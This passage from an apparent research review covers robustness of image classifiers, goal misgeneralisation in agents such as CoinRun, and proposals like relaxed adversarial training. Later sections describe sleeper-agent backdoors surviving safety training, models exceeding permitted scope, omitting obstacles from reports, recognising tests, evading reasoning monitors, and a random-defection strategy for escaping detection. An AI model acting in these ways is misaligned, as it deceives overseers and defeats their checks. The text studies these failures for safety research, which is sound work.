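A metamer can also look natural without being recognisable. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, made metamers that matched several networks at once. Groups of robust convolutional networks and groups of robust transformers both produced natural-looking images, but only those from the convolutional networks were recognisable; those from the transformers scored poorly on recognisability. The study used networks rather than people to score the images.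 This is a reasonable substitute, given how closely the two agreed in Feather and colleagues' experiment, but it does not measure human judgement directly.

### Gradients and the parts of an image that matter to people

Researchers have also looked for human-like features in a network's gradient. The gradient gives the effect on the network's loss of a small change to each pixel value, so it can be displayed as a picture. Standard networks' gradients can look like noise, while those of robust networks tend to look more meaningful to people and are called perceptually aligned. Ilyas and colleagues' Gaussian example offers one possible explanation.

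In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) used a more exact criterion than whether a picture looks meaningful. For each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, they used an attack, which follows the gradient, to search for the smallest l2 perturbation that changed a network's answer. They then compared the perturbation's location with a map from ClickMe, a project in which people marked the parts of pictures that matter for recognition, such as an animal's face or a car's wheels. Their measure, adversarial alignment, is the rank correlation between the perturbation and the map. It is high if an attack has to alter the parts that people use.

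Across 283 networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy generally took larger perturbations to fool (a rank correlation of 0.70), but the perturbations overlapped less with the parts of the image that matter to people (−0.53). The most accurate network, at 89.6%, had an overlap score of −0.15, so attacks on it tended to avoid those parts, while a network with 79.0% accuracy had a score of 0.38.

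The apparent trade-off between robustness and similarity to people is a trend across networks that mostly had no adversarial training. Four ResNets that Linsley and colleagues trained adversarially were partial exceptions. Fooling them took large perturbations and they had moderate alignment with people, though their ImageNet accuracy was relatively low. *Beyond Adversarial Robustness*, a later account of the work by Feng, Linsley and colleagues, reports that adversarial training significantly improved both robustness and alignment. The trade-off therefore comes with the pursuit of ImageNet accuracy, and adversarial training eases it.

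The size of the perturbations is less certain than their location. Each attack took only three steps of projected gradient descent, so a longer search might have found smaller perturbations for some networks.

Moderately aligned networks may still rely on unintended features. Linsley and colleagues report that attacks on adversarially trained networks affected the surroundings at least as much as the object. This is consistent with evidence that such networks can depend heavily on backgrounds.

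A method called the neural harmonizer did better by training a network to make its gradients resemble the ClickMe maps. Attacks needed an average perturbation of 14.7 to fool a harmonised ResNet-50, compared with 24.0 for an adversarially trained one, but the harmonised network was 14 percentage points more accurate on ImageNet. Attacks on harmonised networks also aligned better with the maps than attacks on any other network. This high alignment is partly expected because the maps were both the training target and the test. The result still shows that developers can train directly for attention to particular parts of an image, rather than relying on robustness to produce it.

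### Images on which robust classifiers disagree

Metamers and gradients give indirect evidence about how a network classifies images. A more direct method is to find images that two classifiers confidently label differently, called controversial stimuli, and ask people which label is right. In an earlier study with small images, people usually agreed with the robust classifier when it was paired with a standard one. When both classifiers were robust, the images were often unrecognisable, so people had little to judge.

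In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using BigGAN, a network that generates ImageNet-like pictures. They chose four classifiers (ResNet-101, ViT-B, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L), all adversarially trained with an l-infinity budget of 4/255. Under AutoAttack at that budget, the classifiers had accuracies between 42% and 62%.

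For each image, Reznik and colleagues gave two classifiers different target classes, such as "lion" for one and "race car" for the other. They then searched for a generator input that minimised

−log p₁(A) − log p₂(B),

where p₁(A) is the first classifier's probability for its target class A, and p₂(B) is the second's probability for its target class B. The sum is close to zero only if both classifiers are confident in their different answers. The search adjusted 130 numbers, of which 128 controlled the picture's appearance and two set the mixture of the classes. It needed only the classifiers' outputs, so a classifier could not escape it by hiding its gradients.

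The classes were four animals and four vehicles, which gave 56 ordered pairs of targets. There were six pairs of classifiers, and keeping the three most controversial images for each combination of target pair and classifier pair gave a total of 1,008. Such images were easy to find, as eight searches per combination produced all but 17 of them.

Sixty people each judged 168 images, and each image received ten judgements. Participants saw only the two target labels and chose one, rating their choice as certain, hesitating or guessing. The table shows how often various predictors matched an individual's choice.

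| Predictor | Images | Agreement with individual choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each of the four classifiers | Made to target that classifier | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| Majority of the other nine people who saw the image | The same images | 85.0% to 86.8% |
| Each of the four classifiers | Made to target two of the other three | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| 17 other robust classifiers | All 1,008 | 60.7% to 73.2% (mean 67.3%) |
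| Another individual | All 1,008 | Mean 81.3% |

Ambiguous images alone do not explain the targeted classifiers' low agreement with people. On images where all ten people agreed, the classifiers matched their choice only 45% to 55% of the time. When participants said they were certain, the classifiers matched 48% to 53% of their choices, while the majority choice of other people matched about 93%.

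Accounting for confidence made a small difference. Reznik and colleagues used a score from −1 to 1 that gives more weight to confident answers. ResNet-101 scored 0.10 and ConvNeXt-L 0.15, both significantly above zero, while the two transformers did not differ significantly from zero. All four scored well below predictions from other people.

### Did the selection force the result?

Part of the result follows from the experimenters' choice of images designed to make the classifiers disagree. The two classifiers being compared always favour different labels, so every human choice matches exactly one of them. Average agreement with people across the four classifiers must therefore be about 50%, whatever people see in the images.

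An individual classifier could still have scored above 50% by matching people on most of its images while its opponents did badly. Reznik and colleagues simulated this case by using each classifier in turn as a model of the participants. The simulated participants chose labels with probabilities based on that classifier's preferences, and they disagreed with each other about as much as real people had. The classifier agreed with 85.5% to 87.9% of their choices, even on images made to target it. So if any of the four classifiers had shared people's category boundaries, the experiment could have revealed it.

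The near-chance scores in the simulation rule out a clear winner among the four classifiers, but they don't show how close the classifiers are to human judgement. If all four were equally close, each would still score about 50%, because one member of every pair has to lose. The scores also don't measure the classifiers' accuracy on pictures in general.

The 17 other classifiers from the RobustBench ranking are better evidence on that point, because they were not used to make or select the images. On average, they agreed with a person 14.0 percentage points less often than another person did (95% confidence interval 11.9 to 16.0). They agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, so robust classifiers do not seem to share an alternative way of categorising these images. Each differs from human judgement largely in its own way, as Feather and colleagues found for metamers.

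Even the 67.3% figure is not an estimate for ordinary photographs, because the images come from regions where at least two robust classifiers disagree, and other robust classifiers may be unreliable there too. People faced no equivalent search, since nobody can optimise an image against a particular person's brain. Reznik and colleagues acknowledge that individuals might have similar hidden weaknesses.

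Across the 17 classifiers, agreement with people did not correlate significantly with accuracy under AutoAttack, which ranged from 38.8% to 61.4%, or with ordinary accuracy or model size. With so few classifiers, a correlation would need to be about 0.5 to be significant, so the analysis could have missed a modest benefit from robustness. It does rule out a close link between accuracy under attack and agreement with people.

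Reznik and colleagues state three limits on how far their findings extend. All the classifiers were trained for one threat model, l-infinity perturbations of up to 4/255 on ImageNet. They differed in architecture, data and training recipe, so differences between them can't be traced to any one cause. There was only one trained copy of each, which might have quirks that another copy would lack.

The study also included no standard classifiers, so it cannot show whether adversarial training moved these networks closer to human judgement. The earlier study with small images suggests that it does. The two results are compatible if adversarial training closes only part of a large gap between the networks and human judgement.

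Reznik and colleagues do not regard the disagreements as failures of robustness. Adversarial training constrains a classifier's answers only within a small ball around each training photograph, and the generated images lie outside those balls.

### The space beyond photographs

The region outside those balls is enormous. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimated how much of it a classifier assigns to each class. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a network classified it as, for example, a cat with more than 90% confidence. They collected many such images and measured the number of independent directions in which the images varied.

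A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. The set of images that a standard network confidently classified as cats had about 3,060 dimensions, while the set of real photographs of a CIFAR-10 class had about ten by the same measure. A set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to almost any image, which could explain why a small perturbation is enough to make a network classify a dog as a cat. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had sets with fewer dimensions, as expected if this explanation is right. But even the most robust networks had sets with far more dimensions than the sets of photographs. Images from these networks' sets began to look like the right object only for the few classes with the fewest dimensions.

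The comparison exaggerates the gap between classifiers and people because the human figure comes from photographs rather than from people's judgements. People also recognise cats in cartoons, in strange colours and behind a layer of grain, none of which a sample of ordinary photographs includes. The set of images that people recognise as cats must therefore be larger than the estimate, though it certainly excludes the noise-like images that standard networks classify as cats.

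### Scores for similarity to humans

Hoak and colleagues compared 144 networks on 105 benchmarks from Brain-Score, a collection of tests of similarity to human or animal vision. They also measured the networks' accuracy under AutoAttack at l-infinity budgets of 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255.

Average similarity to brain recordings or human behaviour predicted little about a network's robust accuracy. At the smallest budget, similarity to brain recordings explained 9% of the variation in robust accuracy, and similarity to human behaviour explained 6%. At a budget of 1/255, these figures fell to 3% and zero, and neither was statistically significant. An earlier version of the study by Hoak and colleagues, with 118 networks, found somewhat stronger relationships, with similarity to brain recordings explaining up to 13% of the variation.

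Robustness correlated more strongly with some individual benchmarks than with the averages. More robust networks tended to respond to textures more like V2, a region of the visual cortex, and to classify objects more by shape when shape and texture conflicted. With 105 benchmarks, some correlations will appear by chance, but the result on shape agrees with other studies of adversarially trained networks. Hoak and colleagues also used very small perturbation budgets, so they could compare networks that would all have scored near zero at 4/255. Their results therefore reflect slight differences in robustness among mostly standard networks, as well as the larger effects of adversarial training.

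Shape bias has received particular attention because it seems close to what designers intend. The usual test uses pictures with conflicting cues, such as a bear with the texture of a clock. Of the answers that match either the shape or the texture, shape bias is the fraction that match the shape. People score about 0.96, while a standard ResNet-50 scores 0.21.

In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) tested whether shape bias explains how well a network generalises. They compared 48 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in training, because earlier comparisons had not separated the effects of training from those of architecture. Networks with a stronger shape bias were less accurate on ordinary ImageNet pictures. Among adversarially trained networks, those with a bias near 0.5 did better than those with a weaker or stronger bias, both under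 attack and on sketches and other renditions. For the other networks, shape bias had only a moderate correlation with performance on renditions and no significant correlation with the remaining kinds of generalisation.

The network that did best on ImageNet-A had a shape bias of 0.17. None of the tendencies that Gavrikov and Keuper tested, including two based on spatial frequency, explained generalisation as a whole. They warn that trends among their adversarially trained networks may not hold more widely, because those networks were nearly identical apart from norm and budget.

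A developer can make a network more human-like in one way, such as by increasing its shape bias, without making it more human-like in others. Training on pictures with altered textures increases shape bias, but Feather and colleagues found that the metamers of networks trained this way were no more recognisable to people than those of standard networks.

### Is human judgement the right standard?

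For everyday categories, people's agreement is the best standard available. A picture that BigGAN generated halfway between a lion and a race car doesn't show a real object, so "lion" is the right label only if people would call it that. If they would, a classifier that labels it "race car" is applying the categories differently from people, and its designers would normally count that as a mistake.

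Agreement on a label does not show why it was chosen. A person and a network may both call a blurred brown shape in a meadow a cow, and both may be relying on the meadow. Reznik and colleagues recorded choices and confidence, but not which parts of the image led to them. The ClickMe maps come closer to identifying an intended feature because people marked the parts that matter, but a network could be sensitive to an animal's face and still use it in a way no person would. A test can establish which cue a decision depends on only if it separates the cues, as the tests with stars and moons and with birds on mismatched backgrounds do.

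Human judgement also becomes less useful as a standard as images become harder. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) reanalysed people's answers to images with 65 combinations of distortion and strength. In 11 of these, people did not do significantly better than chance, which left hardly any human judgement to match. At intermediate levels, people's mistakes were more like other people's than networks' mistakes were. The ranking of network families by similarity to humans changed with the difficulty of the images, so a single score can favour one family merely because of the distortions the test includes.

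People also cannot judge patterns they are unable to see, such as the faint ones that helped networks detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. Laboratory tests and X-rays from other hospitals can help show whether such a pattern comes from the disease or from the scanner.

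## Robust behaviour and wrong goals in agents and language models

An image classifier only labels pictures, but an agent acts on what it sees, so its behaviour depends on its goal as well as its perception. A game-playing agent might be able to tell a coin from a wall and still head for the wall. So the last step of the inference, from intended features to the intended objective, can fail even when the earlier steps succeed.

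### Capability and alignment

In *2-D Robustness* (2019), Mikulik proposed dividing robustness into two quantities. Capability robustness is how well a system stays competent in new situations, and alignment robustness is how well it keeps pursuing the goal its designers intended.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that failed in both ways. It had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed each time, and learned to do so by following a partner that knew the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it skilfully followed that partner around the obstacles, although it could observe that it was losing reward.

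The agent skilfully followed the misleading partner and received a strongly negative reward, whereas doing nothing or moving at random would usually have earned it 0 or 1. For this reason, Mikulik argues that more capability robustness is good only if alignment robustness matches it. For some systems, designers might prefer complete confusion in a new situation to competent pursuit of the wrong goal, especially if the system is capable enough to hinder attempts to shut it down.

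A system that competently pursues the wrong goal can bring about bad outcomes that a confused system would never reach by chance. A confused system can still do harm, as when a confused self-driving car hits someone, but only by accident.

### Can behaviour separate skill from goal?

Mikulik acknowledged that there was no obvious way to measure the two quantities separately. In the comments on the post, one reader gave the altered panda as an example of a pure failure of capability, because a classifier has no goal of its own. Another asked why it wasn't a failure of objective, if the objective was to classify pandas accurately.

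The difficulty is general, because an agent can behave the same way whether it pursues an odd goal well or an ordinary goal badly. Suppose a robot searches for a route to a door, picks a poor one and ends up in a corner. An observer who assumed that the search was flawless would conclude that the corner was the robot's goal. The observer cannot rule this out from the robot's behaviour without assuming something about its skill.

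A commenter replied that people can usually experiment on a system as well as observe its behaviour, for example by giving it different instructions or a little extra training. Using this idea, Shah and colleagues provisionally define a system as capable of a task if it can learn the task much faster than an untrained system would. An agent then shows goal misgeneralisation if, in a new setting, it is capable of achieving the intended goal but its behaviour fits some other goal. The definition doesn't specify how much faster the learning must be, and extra training may create a skill as well as reveal one.

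Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, offer a more formal test. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding some outcomes of its actions, and the agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. The test compares two explanations of a path τ that the agent takes. One treats it as an agent pursuing some reward function R, and the other treats it as a device d, a fixed rule that responds to observations without any goal:

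p_agent(τ) = Σ over R of p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ over d of p(τ | d) · η(d)

Here η is the prior probability of each reward function or device. A policy shows goal misgeneralisation if it earns little reward in the new setting and its paths are, on average, more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation.

Langosco and colleagues tried this on paths through a small grid. When the goal moved but the path still led to its old location, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that the path came from an agent. The probability was 0.067 for a path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route. The researchers scripted these paths and considered only goals of reaching a particular square, so the results show that the definition works in a simple case, but they don't show that it can identify the goal of a large network. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*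 (2026) also points out that the definition does not specify what counts as low reward.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example of goal misgeneralisation comes from CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right-hand end. The agents received a reward only for reaching the coin, so the reward matched what the designers wanted.

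When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided obstacles and reached the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. The agents had learned from the varied levels to cope with new arrangements of obstacles, but not to prefer the coin to the end of the level, because the two had always been in the same place. An image classifier that recognises cows by the meadow behind them makes the same kind of mistake.

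In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested agents on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. The standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, only slightly more than the 55.50% for a simple program that always moved right and jumped at random. The program did this well because the coin is often on the way. The standard agent's small advantage may have come only from avoiding monsters. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

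| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
| --- | --- |
| Program that always moves right | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing both possible goals | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose the goal | 71.70% |

ACE is a proprietary method from Aligned AI, the company where two of the five researchers worked. It examined images from 50 levels in which the coin had been moved and produced two guesses about what had earned the reward, one corresponding to the coin and the other to the end of the level. A person could then choose between them. ACE received no reward in the new levels, but it had to see some of them and practise there. It could therefore find the ambiguity only after encountering situations where getting the coin and reaching the end of the level required different behaviour.

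### What was the agent trying to reach?

The agent's behaviour fits at least three explanations. Its goal might have been to move right, to reach the wall at the end, or to get the coin. If its goal was the coin, it failed to recognise the coin away from the wall, which would be a failure of capability.

Langosco and colleagues tested the first two explanations by making the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and each time kept moving right and passed through it, so it was not aiming for the wall.

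The agent's network includes a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from each situation and helps train the part that chooses actions. Across 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. In the levels with a permeable wall, its estimate was highest just before the agent passed through the wall, yet the part that chose actions kept moving the agent right. So a single "learned objective" can describe the agent's behaviour without being stored anywhere inside the agent.

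These experiments do not fully rule out the third explanation, because a network that had never needed to look for coins might not have learned to recognise them in unfamiliar places. A direct test, based on Shah and colleagues' definition, would be to briefly train the finished agent with moved coins and compare its progress with an untrained agent's. If the finished agent quickly began to collect them, it would already have had the skill and lacked only the goal.

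### How much variety does training need?

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, agents were much more likely to collect moved coins, and raising that percentage helped further. Shah and colleagues also found that more varied training prevented goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun.

Variety worked less well in a maze where a mouse had to find cheese. Langosco and colleagues first trained the mouse with the cheese always in the upper right corner, and it went to that corner even when they moved the cheese. They then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner. The mouse did better as the region grew, but it kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though location was no longer a reliable clue.

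Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why an agent may learn the wrong goal even if a few training levels give it low reward for doing so. They call a level distinguishing if an agent can pursue the wrong goal perfectly there and do badly at the intended one. Suppose the reward in each level lies between 0 and 1, and 2% of training levels are distinguishing. An agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere loses at most 0.02 in average reward. If training stops within 0.02 of the best possible average, it may produce this agent.

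The same agent can do very badly after training. If 95% of the new levels are distinguishing and the agent loses more than 0.8 in each by pursuing the wrong goal, its average loss is more than 0.76. The theorem shows only that this can happen. In CoinRun, making 2% of the training levels distinguishing was enough to prevent it.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if the intended goal and a wrong goal favour the same policies throughout training but diverge elsewhere, there is an agent that behaves perfectly in training, remains highly capable in new situations and pursues the wrong goal there. This agent can understand the world entirely correctly, so even perfect perception would not guarantee the intended goal.

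### An adversary that chooses the levels

Adversarial training can address this problem if the adversary changes the situation instead of the pixels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied training that aims for

min over policies π of [ max over levels θ of ( V*(θ) − V(π, θ) ) ],

where V(π, θ) is the average reward that a policy earns in a level and V*(θ) is the most that any policy could earn there. The difference is called regret. The formula has the same structure as Mądry and colleagues' formula for adversarial robustness, with levels in place of perturbations.

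The main theorem assumes that the policy can observe which level it is in, so one policy could in principle get the best possible return in every level and so have no regret. A policy within 0.02 of that ideal loses at most 0.02 in any level, however rare the level was in ordinary training, so it cannot ignore the cheese where doing so would lose more than that. Using regret also stops the adversary from concentrating on impossible levels, where every policy gets little reward but has no regret.

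The guarantee covers only the levels the adversary can choose, and it assumes that the reward is correct in all of them. This set of levels corresponds to the threat model used for images. An adversary that could rearrange the monsters but never move the coin might make an agent better at reaching the end of the level without teaching it to pursue the coin.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested practical versions of the method in three maze games. When levels were drawn at random, agents learned the intended goal only once about 10% of levels were distinguishing in two of the games, and about 1% in the third. The strongest adversarial method worked well in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing. It found high-regret levels, made altered copies of them and trained the agent on those.

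That method relied on a separate program to calculate the best possible reward in each level. In practice, developers would usually have to estimate that reward. When the researchers used the highest reward achieved so far as the estimate, the method did worse than choosing levels at random in a game about collecting keys and opening chests. Agents in that game rarely earned a high reward by chance in the distinguishing levels, so the adversary underestimated how much reward they were missing.

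The adversary also had to be able to produce levels that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one. When the original levels included none, the method was able to prevent agents from learning the wrong goal only if the adversary's alterations could create some.

### Goals in unfamiliar situations

Training may not determine what an agent chooses in a new situation, but the choice need not be random. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes. Some agents learned one goal, and others learned two in succession. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

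The researchers gave each object a score for each agent, with a larger difference between two scores meaning that the agent should choose the higher-scoring object more often. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often for 89.7% of the pairs that the researchers had not used to calculate them. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences among objects they had never had to compare during training.

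Predicting those preferences from the training alone is harder. In Brown and Young's mazes, agents tended to follow shape more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the reverse. Their agent, trained to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The two experiments used different objects and networks, and either difference could have affected which feature the agents learned.

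Brown and Young also found that agents kept preferences from the first stage of training through the second, even when the second goal did not involve them. If the two goals shared a feature, such as being red, agents valued that feature more and learned less about what was new in the second goal. Later training can thus produce the right behaviour in its own setting without replacing an earlier goal. The agents were small networks in simple mazes, but developers also train language models in stages and often use the later stages to correct behaviour.

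### From agents to language models

Language models can make similar mistakes without any reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten examples of dialogues about simple sums. Each sum had two unknown values, and the model had to ask for both before answering. It then handled sums with one or three unknowns correctly. But when they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before giving the right answer, as if the task required at least one question.

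When training is more complicated, it is harder to tell whether a model learned the wrong goal or the goal its training rewarded. InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. It might have learned to be informative even when the information was harmful. But OpenAI had told the people who rated its answers during training to put helpfulness first, so they might have preferred that answer. Shah and colleagues therefore list it only as a possible case of a model learning the wrong goal.

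Robustness tests can also mistake behaviour a model was never trained to avoid for a failure under attack. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, give the example of benchmarks that count copying copyrighted text as a security failure. Some developers never trained their models to avoid this, so those models may copy text even when nobody attacks them. An overall score would make them look less robust, although the attack has not changed their behaviour. Schwinn and colleagues recommend testing each type of harm separately. Comparing a model's behaviour with and without an attack would also help show whether the attack caused the failure.

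### Behaviour that testing does not reach

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models, far weaker than those of 2026, to behave badly under a particular condition. Adversarial training improved the models' behaviour on the prompts tested but did not remove the planted behaviour.

A planted behaviour is a reasonable substitute for a naturally learned one for testing whether a training method can remove it. If adversarial training never produces the behaviour's trigger, it puts little direct pressure on the model to change, whether the behaviour was planted or learned naturally. This is one motivation for relaxed adversarial training, in which the adversary only has to describe a dangerous situation, not construct it.

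The experiment provides much less evidence about how often such behaviour would arise by itself. The researchers chose the condition and rewarded the bad behaviour, while a natural case would have to develop during training meant to produce good behaviour. A natural case might also have a less precise trigger, which testers could find more easily. Brown and Young's agents show that early goals can survive later training even when nobody tries to preserve them, though those goals were also trained on purpose.

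### Does safety training carry over?

OpenAI's results suggest that a more capable model can behave either better or worse than its predecessor. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.6 models were much better at cybersecurity than their predecessors, but more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. Its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, was more capable still. In a new test, OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks and checked whether they exceeded the permitted scope. OpenAI reported that, without the safeguards used in the released product, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none.

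This is encouraging evidence that developers can correct such behaviour, but how much it shows about other situations depends on how closely the test resembled the training. OpenAI made this point about an earlier model, GPT-5.2, which it had tested against instructions hidden in tool outputs. The test examples came from the same collection as the training examples, so good results did not show that the model would resist new attacks.

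Steady overall results can also hide a decline in one kind of conduct. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) presents two models that do better on demanding tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports OpenAI's finding that both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing their work.

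A model might leave out an obstacle because it failed to recognise that the user needed to know, so the omissions don't show that the models wanted to hide anything. Instructing the models to report obstacles could help separate these explanations. If they then did so reliably, they would be capable of it by Shah and colleagues' definition, and a lack of skill could not fully explain the omissions.

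A model's ability to recognise tests makes all such results harder to interpret. Mowshowitz also notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was under evaluation than GPT-6 Astra, and expects tests to become more misleading over time. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its good behaviour depends on a feature that is absent in real use, much as the CoinRun agent's success depended on where the coin was. But a model that recognises a test may still behave the same way elsewhere. To find out, evaluators need to test it in situations it cannot tell apart from real use.

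OpenAI found that models of the GPT-6 Astra class could evade systems that monitor their written reasoning. Most of the evidence came from tests in which researchers told the models to evade monitoring, so it shows what the models can do when asked, not what they would choose to do. Overall, in OpenAI's alignment tests, GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

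## Worst-case guarantees in proposals for aligning AI

When a model such as GPT-6 Astra does well in its developer's alignment tests, the developer could infer limits on what the model will do after release, or infer which goal it pursues. Proposals for aligning AI use robustness to support both inferences, but the two require different premises.

### Limiting behaviour and inferring an objective

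To limit behaviour, a developer chooses a set of situations and a definition of unacceptable behaviour, then shows by testing or proof that the system never behaves unacceptably in those situations. This prevents harm after release, whatever the system's objective, if the set includes every situation the system will meet, the definition covers every harm that matters, and the test or proof is correct. A speed limiter similarly holds a lorry to 90 km/h whatever the driver wants.

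To infer a system's objective, a developer treats good behaviour in hard tests as evidence that the system pursues the intended goal, and expects it to pursue that goal in untested situations. This inference assumes that a system with a different goal would probably have failed the tests. Suppose the developer initially considers the intended goal and a wrong one equally likely, and a system with the intended goal would always pass. If a system with the wrong goal would pass 1% of the time, a pass raises the probability of the intended goal to 99%. If it would pass 90% of the time, a pass raises that probability only to 53%.

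Tests on CoinRun's training levels would not have shown whether an agent was seeking the coin, because an agent heading for the end of the level would have passed them just as easily. For the same reason, good test results are weaker evidence when the model can recognise tests.

### Situations that nobody can construct

Adversarial training can help limit behaviour, but the adversary has to produce the inputs on which the model fails. Some of these inputs belong to future situations that nobody can fully predict. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) develops a proposal by Paul Christiano for dealing with this problem.

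Christiano's proposal separates performance, which only has to be good on average, from acceptability, which has to hold every time. He leaves the exact meaning of "acceptable" open, but a model that always behaves acceptably and does well on average should be good enough, and requiring acceptability should not make training much harder. Honest mistakes and failures to do anything useful are both acceptable. This makes a worst-case guarantee more realistic, because a model that cannot solve a problem can still behave acceptably.

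The relaxation lets the adversary submit a description of a situation, called a pseudo-input, instead of a concrete input. If an AI manages a company's payments, an ordinary adversary would have to write a complete set of messages and accounts that leads the AI to steal, while a relaxed adversary could submit "the only person who checks transfers is away". Christiano would not allow a description such as "an input that makes the AI want to steal", because no model could be guaranteed to behave well on inputs defined by its own bad reaction.

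Hubinger weights each description by how likely it is to apply after release. The training penalty is then roughly

max over descriptions α of [ P(α) · P(unacceptable behaviour | α) ].

If one input in 1,000 fits the description and the AI would steal on 20% of those inputs, it would behave unacceptably on at least 0.02% of all inputs. Weighting by how often a description applies also reduces the need to ban unfair descriptions, since one that almost never applies adds almost nothing to the penalty.

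Nobody can run a model on a description of a situation, so an overseer has to predict what the model would do. In Hubinger's version, the overseer is a strengthened copy of the model, at first with people involved. It needs transparency tools (methods for inspecting a network's internal workings) to determine whether the model would behave unacceptably in that situation. A copy of an untrustworthy model might also be untrustworthy, so Hubinger suggests that an earlier, trusted version could do the checking.

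Relaxed adversarial training requires the overseer to know something about how the model makes decisions, in order to predict what the model would do in situations that nobody can build. A limit on behaviour was supposed to make such knowledge unnecessary. The overseer's tools must also withstand deception, because a model can lower its penalty either by becoming acceptable or by becoming harder to interpret.

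### What a million acceptable steps show

Hubinger also asks how much assurance a developer would get from a good training record alone. Let p be the probability that a model behaves acceptably at any one step, and assume the steps are independent and p is the same in training and deployment. Under a uniform prior, every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely before any steps are observed.

The probability of m acceptable training steps in a row is pᵐ. By Bayes' rule, the distribution of p after seeing them is proportional to pᵐ, and it must integrate to 1, so its density is (m + 1)pᵐ. The chance that the next n steps are all acceptable is the average of pⁿ over this distribution:

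∫₀¹ pⁿ · (m + 1)pᵐ dp = (m + 1)/(m + n + 1).

The chance of at least one failure in deployment is what remains:

n/(m + n + 1).

The table shows the result after a million acceptable training steps. The last column comes from the same model and equals n(n − 1)/((m + n)(m + n + 1)).

| Deployment steps | Chance of at least one failure | Chance of at least two failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 0.01% |
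| 100,000 | 9.1% | 0.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 25% |
| 100,000,000 | 99% | 98% |

Training must therefore be much longer than deployment for the assurance to be strong, but developers usually want the opposite. Hubinger points out that a developer who can survive one failure but not several gets a much better guarantee, as the first two rows show.

The baseline limits even a model that is trying to fail. Suppose a model aims to misbehave at least once after release without having done so in training, but cannot tell training from deployment. Its best strategy is to misbehave at random at a fixed low rate. With m = 1,000,000 training steps and n = 10,000 deployment steps, that rate is about one step in a million. The model would get through training without misbehaving 37% of the time. If it did, it would misbehave after release with probability n/(m + n), again about 1%.

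That result depends on the model being unable to tell the two periods apart, and the calculation depends on p being the same in both. An unbroken run of 100,000 successes in CoinRun's training levels would imply about a 1% chance of any failure in the next 1,000 levels. But when Armstrong and colleagues moved the coin, their standard agent missed it in 41% of levels. More training levels with the coin in its original place would have lowered the formula's estimate, but the estimate still wouldn't have applied to levels where the coin had moved.

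Hubinger thinks the assumption may be very hard to satisfy, because it seems to require no detectable difference between training and deployment. A model's behavior may also depend on conditions that testers cannot produce. Even without deception, the world changes after release. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give the example of a self-driving car that has driven a million miles safely. Its record may stop being a good guide to its future safety if other drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them.

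### A trial with injury-free stories

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) tested how far ordinary adversarial training could reduce rare failures. The team, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, used a language model to add one sentence to a three-sentence story excerpt. A separate classifier estimated the probability that the new sentence introduced an injury to a character, and blocked the sentence if the probability was too high. Any injury that got through counted as a catastrophe. The threat model had no norm or budget, so attackers could write whatever they liked.

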